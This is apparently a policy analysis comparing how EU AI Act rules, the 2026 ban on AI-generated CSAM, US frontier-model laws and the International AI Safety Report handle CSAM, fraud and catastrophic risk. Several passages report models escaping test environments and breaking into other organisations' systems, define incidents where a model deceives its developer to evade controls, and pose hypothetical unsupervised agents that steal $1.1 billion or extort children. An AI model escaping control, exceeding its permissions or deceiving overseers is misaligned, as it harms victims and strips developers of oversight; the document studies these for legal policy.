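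| Identify the systemic risks | Decides which risks on the list are systemic | The company can defend leaving it out |

CSAM passes the first step because signatories "will draw upon" the Code's examples when they compile the list, and those examples include both CSAM and NCII. Signatories must also take account of past incidents and relevant information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on models. The AI Office could therefore press companies to consider CSAM.

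At the second step, the three essential characteristics repeat the parts of the legal definition. The contributing characteristics include whether a risk grows with a model's capabilities or reach, whether the harm happens quickly or is hard to reverse, and whether a few people can do disproportionate damage. CSAM has most of these. Images can circulate for decades, and one offender can make thousands. But under the Code, contributing characteristics are supporting evidence, so they probably cannot make up for a missing essential characteristic.

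Whether a risk counts as systemic therefore depends on whether it is specific to the most advanced models. Suppose a new general-purpose model could make realistic video of an identifiable child from a single photograph, and no older or smaller model could. The risk would be specific to that model's capabilities, so its developer should treat the risk as systemic. Once small open-weight models could do the same, the risk would no longer be specific to the leading models, even though more offenders could commit the crime. The American guideline's test of marginal risk has a similar effect.

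A leading model could still attract people who would never install an image generator, so its developer has good reason to test it. But under the Code, reach is only a contributing characteristic.

The third step leaves the decision to the signatory, although the AI Office can question it. A signatory can therefore follow the whole procedure without testing for CSAM, even though the Code lists it. A company that did classify CSAM as a systemic risk would have trouble with the required tests, because the Code requires evaluators to be at least as good as likely offenders at drawing out a model's dangerous abilities. For CSAM, that could mean producing images that are illegal in countries such as Germany.

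### How the list changed during drafting

The compulsory list was longer at first. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft* lists six risks from the November 2024 draft, including large-scale discrimination. The table tracks discrimination, CSAM and NCII through the later versions.

| Version | Risks that signatories had to assess | Discrimination | CSAM and NCII |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, discrimination | Compulsory | Not on the main list |
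| Second draft | Cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, discrimination, loss of human oversight | Compulsory if illegal and large-scale | "Additional risks for consideration" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, loss of control | Optional | Optional |
| Final Code, July 2025 | The same four | An example to draw upon | Examples to draw upon |

The drafters said they chose the risks in the second version by considering the legal definition, whether major international documents recognised a risk, and whether a developer could assess it with existing or foreseeable methods. CSAM was well recognised in those documents, but criminal law made it hard to assess.

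The third draft, published on 11 March 2025, prompted the main dispute. In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, joined the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and others in asking the Commission to put CSAM, NCII and fundamental rights on the compulsory list of risks. They objected that the draft had "downgraded" these risks to voluntary ones. This was true of discrimination, but CSAM and NCII had never been on the compulsory list. The change for those two was smaller, because signatories had earlier committed to considering them and the third draft listed them only for "potential consideration".

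According to their critics, one of the drafters' three reasons for the shorter list was that companies would find it easier to comply if the Code built on safety frameworks they already used. 5Rights Foundation and its allies replied that only one of those frameworks seriously addressed human rights and CSAM. If so, the drafters were using companies' existing practice to determine what the law should require.

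The drafters also thought that other laws and the AI Act's own rules for finished products dealt better with these risks. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) identified gaps in that protection. A product built on a risky model may not fall into any category the Act regulates. The Digital Services Act's strictest duties apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so they cover a model's developer only if it also runs such a service.

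Each side was partly right about CSAM. Product rules are a good way to address it, because much of the danger depends on a service's filters and who can use it. But in March 2025 the AI Act had no product rule against CSAM, and legislators had to add one the following year.

The third reason was the legal definition, under which a systemic risk must come from high-impact capabilities. CDT argued that this reading imposed an extra condition on models that the law already treated as risky because of their scale. It cited research finding that larger models processed African American English better but showed more bias against it. The joint letter also cited the politicians who had negotiated the Act. They had written to the Commission that systemic risks were significant because of their reach or foreseeable harm and needed no further narrowing.

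The drafters had the better argument, since the definition opens by requiring that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. Legislators can explain what they meant, but only an amendment can remove that requirement. CDT's example shows that discrimination can get worse as models improve, which supports its case for that risk. The example supports its case for CSAM less, because much weaker models can already produce CSAM.

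In *EU AI Act* (2025), Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, proposed keeping cyberattacks as the only compulsory risk on the list and making weapons, manipulation and loss of control optional for at least two years. It argued that there was no scientific consensus on how to assess these three, and that large companies could therefore produce tests that looked relevant while small open developers could not prove they had taken enough care.

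Hugging Face's point about cost remains reasonable, but later events count against its view of loss of control, which it called "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face was one of the victims.

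The final Code kept the four risks and strengthened the wording on CSAM and NCII by making them examples that signatories must draw upon. However, the chairs of the drafting groups asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They had written the chapter assuming that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. If the Commission adopted their view, companies would have even stronger grounds for leaving CSAM out.

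### The 2026 ban

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to simplify the AI Act. The European Parliament's negotiator, Michael McNamara, said that a ban on "nudification" apps, which undress people in photographs, was a key part of Parliament's negotiating position (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*). Parliament approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *AI Act*). The Council, which represents the member states, approved it on 29 June 2026, and the presidents of both institutions signed it on 8 July (Radel-Cormann, 2026, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*).

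The amendments entered into force on 27 July, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The same package that introduced this strict rule against a common harm also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

The ban covers two kinds of material. One is CSAM, as an EU directive of 2011 defines it. The other is realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. Under the text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company may not put an AI system on the EU market in either of two cases:

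- The company intends the system to make such material.
- The system foreseeably and reproducibly makes such material without significant technical modification, and it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

Companies also may not use any AI system to make the material. A user who generates it by accident does not break this rule.

For CSAM, the ban closes two gaps in frameworks built around frontier models. It has no minimum amount of training computation, so it covers the small image generators that the systemic-risk duties leave out. A company also cannot avoid the ban by arguing that its product adds little to what older tools could do.

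The explanatory part of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes from the ban realistic pictures of partly undressed adults if no intimate parts are visible. Many of the Grok images from January 2026 showed women in bikinis or underwear, and the ban would not cover such pictures unless they exposed more. But it would cover an image editor that removed the clothes entirely.

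Responsibility is harder to assign for open-weight models. Legislators accepted that corrective measures should depend partly on how a developer releases its system, and gave open-source releases as an example, but they did not define "significant technical modification". If a user can make CSAM only after installing a small add-on file, the AI Office or a court will have to decide whether that modification was significant, which may determine whether the original developer is responsible.

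A third gap is the Act's coverage of private individuals. The AI Act's definition of a "deployer", its term for someone who uses an AI system, excludes personal, non-professional use. A pupil who uses an app at home to make a fake nude image from a classmate's photograph would therefore not break the Act, although the company that supplied the app might. The pupil's conduct is a matter for national criminal law.

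No comparable ban exists for AI systems that help people commit fraud. Such a ban would be harder to write, because a system that imitates a voice or drafts a persuasive letter has many lawful uses.

### How a ban differs from a duty to assess

Suppose two companies offer image editors. The first writes a careful risk assessment and concludes that its safeguards against CSAM are good enough, but users easily get past them. The second never writes an assessment, but its safeguards work. Under a duty to assess and reduce the risk, a regulator would examine the first company's reasoning and fault the second for not writing an assessment. Under the ban, the first company may be breaking the law and the second is not.

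No company may supply tools designed to make CSAM, however carefully it has assessed them. An app that makes intimate images of adults can be lawful only if it reliably obtains and records the consent of the person shown.

For a general-purpose editor, the ban works more like a duty to reduce risk. The European Union regards safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, but it sets no permitted failure rate. If users made a million attempts a year and the filters stopped 99.9% of them, 1,000 illegal images would still get through. A regulator could reasonably accept that result if no competitor did better, or reject it if the company had ignored a known weakness.

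The ban on CSAM gives companies a strong reason to test their systems, since they cannot otherwise know their failure rate. Legislators stated that the ban should not prevent legitimate red teaming to check compliance, but they tied this to defences in national law. A company that tests for CSAM may therefore be safe from enforcement by the AI Office and still risk prosecution in a member state whose criminal law has no such defence.

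### Platforms and offenders

Two other parts of EU law deal with what happens after someone has made an image. One is the Digital Services Act, the basis of the Commission's Grok case. The act's "systemic risks" don't have to be connected to advanced AI capabilities, so an image can be part of a systemic risk for the platform that spreads it but not for the developer whose model produced it.

A revised directive on child sexual abuse would deal with offenders by requiring member states to criminalise the production and sharing of AI-generated abuse material and of manuals for abusers. Swirsky (2025) explained these requirements in *Global leaders and AI developers can act now to prioritise child safety*, while legislators were negotiating the directive. The AI Act amendments of July 2026 still rely on the 2011 directive for their definition of CSAM, which suggests that the revision had not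 yet replaced it.

The revision matters because many offenders are neither companies nor professional users of AI. Swirsky, who leads policy work at the IWF, describes one offender who shared links to models adapted to depict 128 victims. If that person was not running a business, the AI Act's ban on supplying such systems might not apply.

| EU law | Who has to comply | What breaks the rule | Does it cover CSAM? |
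|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Developers of the most capable models | Failing to assess or reduce a systemic risk | Only if the risk is specific to advanced capabilities |
| AI Act, ban | Companies that supply AI systems or use them professionally | Supplying a system made for the purpose or without adequate safeguards, or using any system to make the material | Yes |
| Digital Services Act, systemic-risk duties | Very large platforms and search engines | Failing to assess or reduce the risks of the service | Yes |
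| Revised directive on child sexual abuse | Offenders, through national criminal law | Making or sharing the material | Yes, once adopted and put into national law |

In October 2026 the IWF urged the EU to act after finding more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. Some showed children under two. Legislators had already adopted the ban by then, but it did not yet apply, so these figures do not measure its effect. The IWF also wants the EU to restore a lapsed exemption from its privacy rules that allowed platforms to scan for abuse material. The ban cannot replace this scanning, which finds images after someone has shared them, whichever tool produced them.

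### Who enforces the rules

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. According to AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, enforcement starts one year after that date for new models and two years after it for those already on the market. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information about newer models, evaluate them, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act's maximum fine for banned practices is 7% or €35 million.

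The AI Office and national authorities split enforcement of the ban. The AI Office alone supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that form part of a very large platform. Grok on X fits both descriptions. National authorities supervise most other systems, including a nudification app that a small company builds on someone else's model. They can ask the AI Office to examine a system it supervises, and the Office must tell them within four months whether it will act.

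Under this division, the AI Office supervises the large companies, while national authorities supervise many of the apps designed for abuse, whose makers may be hard to find. The AI Office can inspect premises, impose fines and have a system withdrawn from the market, but it needs enough staff to do this. In 2025 the chairs of the Code's drafting groups wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to grow to 200. The 2026 amendments include a promise of "adequate resources" for the office but no figure.

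The EU's first investigations under its powers over AI models will probably concern cyberattacks and loss of control. In October 2026 the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the escaped models, and the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as December, according to Yicai's *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查* (2026). On 6 December Stanciuc reported that the EU was still assessing the companies' replies.

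The ban had applied for only four days by then, and the Commission's Grok case had been open since January under a different law, so it would be wrong to conclude that the Commission cares less about CSAM. The incidents do show how the compulsory list affects enforcement. Cyberattacks and loss of control are both on it, so the Commission does not first have to prove that they are systemic risks. If a frontier model produced CSAM, the Commission would have an easier case under the ban than under the systemic-risk duties.

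The Commission may face a different legal obstacle in the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. The models escaped during tests, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers those tests. The exemption is less of a problem for the ban on sexual imagery, because offenders mostly use systems that have already been released.

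## American laws that set a casualty or damage threshold

The frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois all deal with "catastrophic risk", which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in lost or damaged property. Their definition leaves out CSAM, and it covers fraud only if an AI system commits it on a huge scale without human supervision. The EU's legal definition of systemic risk does not specify a number of victims.

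### Three state laws and a federal draft

California's Senate Bill 53 came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and signed negotiated amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

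New York's original law used the term "critical harm" and covered developers based on their spending on computing power. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amendments replaced that term with California's definition of catastrophic risk and the spending test with one based on revenue.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, then proposed a federal version, the Great American AI Act. They released it on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft to get comments before formally introducing a bill (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026)).

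All four texts define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. This is ten times the EU's threshold, so these texts also do not cover the small image generators that many offenders use. Most of the duties apply only to large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Large developers must publish a safety framework describing how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what they do to reduce that risk, and how they use outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. The state laws also require developers to send officials regular confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

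The state laws also require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include any harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or bodily injuries that follow from the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

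| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Federal draft of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Not law |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 | Yes |
| Time allowed to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 | Every six months |
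| Filing on the company's ownership | No | At least every two years | At least every year | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation for each day |

Under all four texts, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority about an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

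### The definition in SB 53

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation, gives a long definition of catastrophic risk that is easier to apply in parts. A developer has to foresee a material risk that meets all of these conditions:

- **Harm.** A frontier model would play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property losses or damage above $1 billion.
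- **One event.** The harm would arise from "a single incident".
- **Conduct.** In that incident the model would do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or one of four named crimes with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or evade the control of its developer or user.

The four crimes are murder, assault, extortion and "theft, including theft by false pretense". Theft by false pretense means obtaining property by lying, so the clause covers much of what people call fraud.

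The law also excludes risks from information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion resembles the marginal-risk test in the American guideline on misuse, but it is stricter in one way, because a developer cannot excuse its model by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer.

The grammar leaves some doubt about whether "single incident" applies to deaths as well as to property. If it applied only to property, the list of conduct that follows would also apply only to property, and a developer would have to plan for any 51 deaths its model contributed to. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reads the phrase as covering both, which is more plausible.

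New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use almost identical wording, so the three hypothetical cases below would probably have the same results in all three states. Each case assumes that the AI system involved is a frontier model.

| Condition | Users make 5,000 abuse images of 300 children | Criminals take $1.2 billion in 60,000 scams | One AI agent steals $1.1 billion |
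|---|---|---|---|
| Harm above the threshold | Only if "serious injury" includes psychological harm | Yes | Yes |
| "Single incident" | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Listed conduct | No | No, because people direct the scams | Yes |
| Catastrophic risk? | No | No | Yes |

### Thousands of abuse images

In the first case, many users get past the filters of a popular chatbot and make 5,000 abuse images of 300 children. Nobody dies, so whether the case meets the harm condition depends on the meaning of "serious injury", which SB 53 does not define. The law uses the narrower phrase "bodily injury" elsewhere, so a court could decide that "serious injury" includes lasting psychological harm. If it did, 300 victims would be well above the threshold.

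The next condition is harder to meet because the users acted separately. The most natural reading is that each of them caused a separate incident, usually with one or a few victims, but California's attorney general could argue that the faulty filter was one incident with 300 victims.

Even if that argument succeeded, the case would fail because the conduct does not qualify. Making CSAM is not murder, assault, extortion, theft or help with a weapon, and there was human involvement because a person requested each picture. The last kind of qualifying conduct is a model evading its developer's control, but here the users evaded the controls and the model followed their requests.

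Even if legislators deleted "single incident" from SB 53 and lowered the threshold from 50 victims to one, the law would not cover the images, because its list of conduct does not include the crime. To cover them, legislators would have to add the crime to the list and remove the condition about human oversight for it.

An exception is possible where an AI agent blackmails children. Suppose an agent, with no person supervising it, made fake nude images of 100 children and threatened to publish them. Extortion is on the list, so this could be a catastrophic risk if the children's suffering counted as serious injury and the whole campaign counted as one incident. The law would apply because of the threats, and the images would matter only as the means of making them.

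### A billion dollars in separate scams

In the second case, 1,000 criminals use the same model to write messages for 60,000 scams, and each victim loses $20,000, for a total of $1.2 billion. Money is property under SB 53, which covers both tangible and intangible property, and tricking someone into sending it can be theft by false pretense.

Either of two phrases would still be enough to exclude the case. No single scam comes anywhere near $1 billion, so none is a "single incident" of the required size. The model also does not act without meaningful human oversight, because the criminals choose the victims, read the replies and collect the money.

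The damage threshold is high compared with recorded fraud losses. The FBI put total losses in 2025 complaints that mentioned AI at $893 million, which would fall short of the threshold even if the whole year were counted as one incident.

The law is harder to apply if a single agent contacts all 60,000 people itself and its owner merely receives the money. The oversight condition might be met, although a court would have to decide whether setting up the agent and collecting the proceeds was "meaningful" supervision. The law does not define "incident" either, so one agent's continuous campaign could count as a single theft of $1.2 billion or as 60,000 small ones. Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours treating the campaign as one incident, but fraud is not among the purposes in the law's opening findings.

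The June federal draft would have made this question less important. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft's definition of catastrophic risk omitted the single-incident requirement, so losses from many scams could perhaps have been added together. The criminals in the original example would still have been outside the definition if the draft kept the states' condition on human oversight. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated 22 July, again refers to "a single incident" in its definition.

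### One agent that steals a billion dollars

In the third case, an unsupervised AI agent poses as an employee of a cryptocurrency exchange and transfers $1.1 billion to accounts it has opened. This meets every condition. The law requires an amount over $1 billion, cryptocurrency is intangible property, and the transfers are parts of one operation. The conduct would be theft by false pretense if a human did it, and it might also be a cyberattack.

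Small changes to the facts would reverse the result. If an accomplice checked and approved each transfer, the theft clause would not apply, even though the exchange lost the same amount. If the agent stole $700 million and the news caused the exchange's shares to lose $2 billion in value, the loss would still be too small, because SB 53 excludes losses in the value of equity.

The condition on human oversight applies to cyberattacks and the four crimes but not to weapons. The definition therefore covers a terrorist who gets expert-level help with a pathogen, but not a fraudster who gets the same level of help with a $2 billion theft or a hacker who directs a model through a very destructive attack. Legislators were concerned with what a model enables people to do with weapons, but with theft they were concerned with what it might do by itself, so the theft provision is closer to a rule about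 autonomous AI than to a rule about fraud.

A theft like this would be a critical safety incident, which the developer would have to report within 15 days in California or 72 hours in the other two states. SB 53 would not require the developer to repay the exchange. A large developer that failed to report the theft could be fined up to $1 million, which is less than 0.1% of the sum stolen. It could also be fined for breaking its own published framework. These laws enforce duties to plan, disclose and report, while compensation falls under other parts of the law.

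### How the same states deal with common harms

SB 53 states that its duties are "cumulative" with duties under other laws and do not relieve anyone of those other duties. The New York and Illinois laws have the same provision. A company that follows its framework for catastrophic risk can therefore still break a law on CSAM.

Stanford CIS (2025), a centre that studies law and the internet, counts dozens of state laws on AI-generated CSAM enacted in recent years. California has laws on deepfakes, including several that Newsom signed in 2024. California and New York also regulate companion chatbots, which hold personal conversations with users. Kilpatrick's *Big Headlines, Modest Impact* gives the example of a requirement to remind children periodically that the chatbot is not a person. States can also use consumer-protection laws, as Virginia and Oregon are doing against Elon Musk's companies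 over the Grok images.

These laws mostly apply once somebody has made an image or a company has put a product in front of the public. They do not give a state the same view inside a developer that the frontier laws provide. Three of SB 53's provisions show the difference:

| Situation at a large developer | If it concerns a catastrophic risk | If it concerns CSAM |
|---|---|---|
| The company tests a new model before release | It must publish a summary of its assessment and the results | It has to state any general restrictions on use, but not whether they work |
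| The company makes a false statement about its safeguards | The attorney general can seek a fine under SB 53 | The attorney general would need another law, such as one on consumer protection |
| A safety employee reports a serious danger | SB 53 protects the employee from retaliation | The employee has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, unless the company has also broken SB 53 |

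A legislature could extend these duties to common harms without treating them as catastrophes. In Illinois, Representative Daniel Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* would have done this for children. It would have required frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish a combined "public safety and child protection plan", with incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. The duties would have resembled those in SB 315 but also covered companies that offer popular chatbots without training a frontier model. The state enacted SB 315 without the part on children.

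SB 53's update process is unlikely to extend the law to common harms. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered, but it does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's new office, by contrast, can recommend any change to the RAISE Act in the annual reports it will publish from 2028.

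### The White House framework

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. Stanford CIS strongly criticized the order but noted that it appeared to direct federal officials to leave alone state laws on AI-generated CSAM and children's online safety.

The order influenced what state legislators tried to pass. *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*, published by MultiState, reports that bills on frontier models stalled or changed in Nebraska, Florida and Utah after federal pressure, while child-safety measures advanced. Legislators increasingly saw companion chatbots as a safer subject to regulate. The exemption therefore favoured action on common harms over catastrophic ones, at least where children were the victims.

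In March 2026 the White House published a National Policy Framework for AI, which has no legal force but asks Congress for a law that would preempt, or override, many state rules. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes seven areas of recommendations, the first of which is protecting children. Law360's *Prepping for White House's Proposed AI Framework* reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, called preemption a give-and-take that had to come with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

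The main exception is for "generally applicable" laws that protect children, such as bans on CSAM, even where the material comes from an AI system. A ban on possessing any CSAM clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a law written only for AI-generated CSAM does, since it singles out AI. The example suggests that the White House wanted states to keep AI-specific bans, but the words "generally applicable" suggest the opposite. Kilpatrick thinks the chatbot reminders in California and New York would not survive, although they too protect children.

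The framework is also unclear about who can be punished. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* says the framework contains "something like a liability shield" against state penalties for developers when other people use their models unlawfully. If a user makes CSAM with a company's image generator, the state could prosecute the user under a law that the framework leaves in force. Whether it could also penalise the company for inadequate safeguards depends on whether the exception for children's laws takes priority over the shield. The EU's 2026 ban, by contrast, applies to companies that supply a system without adequate safeguards.

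The framework would be more likely to override state laws on catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, than state laws about children. It would override state laws that impose "undue burdens", including those that regulate how companies develop AI. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 all regulate developers, so they would be clear candidates, and the exception for generally applicable laws would not cover them.

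### The dispute over the Great American AI Act

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Obernolte and Trahan's later draft was narrower. It would have overridden only state laws that specifically regulate the development of an AI model, and only for three years.

In exchange, the draft offered federal rules on catastrophic risk that were in some ways stronger. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license private auditors to judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, lists those risks as cybersecurity, biosecurity, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. The draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, five times as much as the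 separate House bill on its funding. According to LawAI's legal commentary on the draft, Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support it.

The draft addressed fraud as a crime committed by users. It would have raised the maximum fine for crimes such as wire fraud and bank fraud from $1 million to $2 million and increased penalties when the offender used AI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. The draft had no equivalent section on CSAM.

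Critics objected that the draft did less for children than existing state laws. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, welcomed its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he argued in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and that state laws did "far more" on child safety and consumer protection. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* (2026) warned that the draft would freeze state laws protecting children, workers and consumers. The group's president, Brad Carson, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current minimum standard into a maximum.

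The sponsors replied that states would keep their laws on everything from a model's deployment onwards, including how a company offers a product and how people use it. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan also said that generally applicable laws, including CSAM laws, would remain in force, as would product-liability claims.

The reply answers much of the objection. Nearly all the state laws on common harms cover making and sharing images or how companies offer chatbots, and the draft would have left those laws in place. Steinhauser was right that the draft added no child-safety duties, but a federal law that leaves state protections in place does not need to match them.

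The reply is weaker for rules that apply before release. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that many state laws do not separate development from deployment. A chatbot law might require a company to change how it trains or tests a model, and a court could treat that as regulating development. This is a particular problem for CSAM because some of the most useful safeguards, such as removing abuse images from training data, must happen before release. The table applies the wording of both federal proposals to several kinds of state law. Some of the results are uncertain because no court has interpreted either text.

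| State law | White House framework | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on possessing any CSAM | Survives | Survives |
| Ban on making CSAM with AI, and no other CSAM | Probably survives | Survives, as a law on use |
| Penalty for a company whose released model lets users make CSAM | Unclear | Probably survives |
| Reminders to children that a chatbot is not a person | Overridden, in Kilpatrick's view | Survives |
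| Duty to remove CSAM from training data | Unclear | Probably overridden |
| Duty to test a model for CSAM before release | Unclear | Probably overridden |
| SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | Probably overridden | Replaced by federal rules |

California's AB 2013 requires developers of any size to publish a summary of their training data, so it covers makers of small image generators, whom the frontier laws miss. The draft's sponsors said openly that it would override AB 2013, to spare start-ups and open-source developers the work. A general summary would rarely reveal abuse images, but it gives outsiders some idea of where a developer got its data and whether that source has had problems before.

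Congress is also considering rules for children in separate bills. The Future of Privacy Forum lists five on chatbots, including the GUARD Act. Handling child safety separately may be sensible, but a bill on catastrophic risk could then override state rules on testing before any federal rule on child safety replaced them.

### Where the federal proposals stand

The FRONTIER Act of July reworked the June draft's rules on catastrophic risk and expanded them in one respect. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post, notes that three of the Act's four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and loss of control. An agent that broke out of a test environment could therefore trigger a report even if it injured nobody and stole nothing. By contrast, a model that users had made into a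 large source of CSAM would still not meet the definition of catastrophic risk unless its conduct was on the list.

From 1 January 2027, two more state laws will require a large developer to have a current disclosure statement on file to develop or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois, according to the texts published by the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly. This Congress ends two days later, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any federal bill that has not passed both houses.

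## The International AI Safety Report and the network of institutes

The American laws on frontier models leave out CSAM because they apply only to very large losses caused in a few listed ways. The International AI Safety Report, a review of research on general-purpose AI, sets no such threshold, and its chapter on risks covers CSAM and fraud alongside biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The report has no legal force, and its writers do not test models themselves.

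### Who commissions and writes the review

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 30 nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks from frontier AI, according to the UK government. Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report, and the UK AI Security Institute houses its secretariat, according to a press release from the report. In January 2025 the UK government said it would keep providing the secretariat until countries agreed on a long-term international home.

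The report's chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who also helped write the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. Governments nominate experts to a panel that comments on drafts, but the writers decide what to include and do not recommend policies. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) lists panel members from 30 countries, including China and the United States. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) names China again but not the United States.

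### How the two editions arrange the harms

Both editions divide risks into malicious use, malfunctions and "systemic" risks. CSAM and fraud come under malicious use, along with weapons and cyberattacks, while loss of control counts as a malfunction. "Systemic" here refers to the effects of widespread use, such as lost jobs, which is different from its meaning in EU law. The table gives the approximate length of some sections.

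| Subject | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake content and crime, including fraud and CSAM | 5 pages | 5 pages |
| Manipulation | 5 pages | 7 pages |
| Cyberattacks | 7 pages | 7 pages |
| Biological and chemical weapons | 9 pages | 7 pages |
| Loss of control | 10 pages | 8 pages |
| Bias | 8 pages | No section |
| Environment, privacy and copyright | 21 pages | No sections |

Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope of the second edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They reasoned that a careful review is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and that other bodies were assessing the broader effects of AI. One of these bodies, a UN panel, has since published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

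CSAM is an odd fit for this narrower scope, since offenders often make it with small image generators that are far from frontier models. It may have stayed in scope because the review's definition of general-purpose AI sets no minimum model size and includes image and video generators. The American guideline on misuse, by contrast, applies only to very large models.

The report's second edition kept CSAM and fraud and dropped bias, as did the UK institute's remit. The institute runs the secretariat, but that doesn't show that it chose the subjects. The writers had full discretion, and they also cover labour markets, which the government did not mention when it renamed the institute.

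### The evidence for CSAM and for biological weapons

Each edition has about a paragraph on AI-generated CSAM. In 2025 Bengio cited the discovery of hundreds of abuse images in a dataset used to train image generators, and reports of pupils using "nudify" apps on classmates. He also cited a British survey of adults who had recently seen sexual deepfakes, 17% of whom thought some of the images showed minors. That figure depends on viewers' guesses about age and doesn't measure how many such images exist.

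The 2026 edition drops the survey and adds a study in which 17 American educators described growing concern about fake intimate images in schools. Bengio and colleagues write that reported incidents are rising but that the overall prevalence is unclear.

| | CSAM | Fraud | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence in the 2026 edition | Incident reports, a search of training data, a small study of educators | Documented cases, tests of whether listeners recognise cloned voices | Benchmarks, comparisons with experts, controlled trials, companies' assessments |
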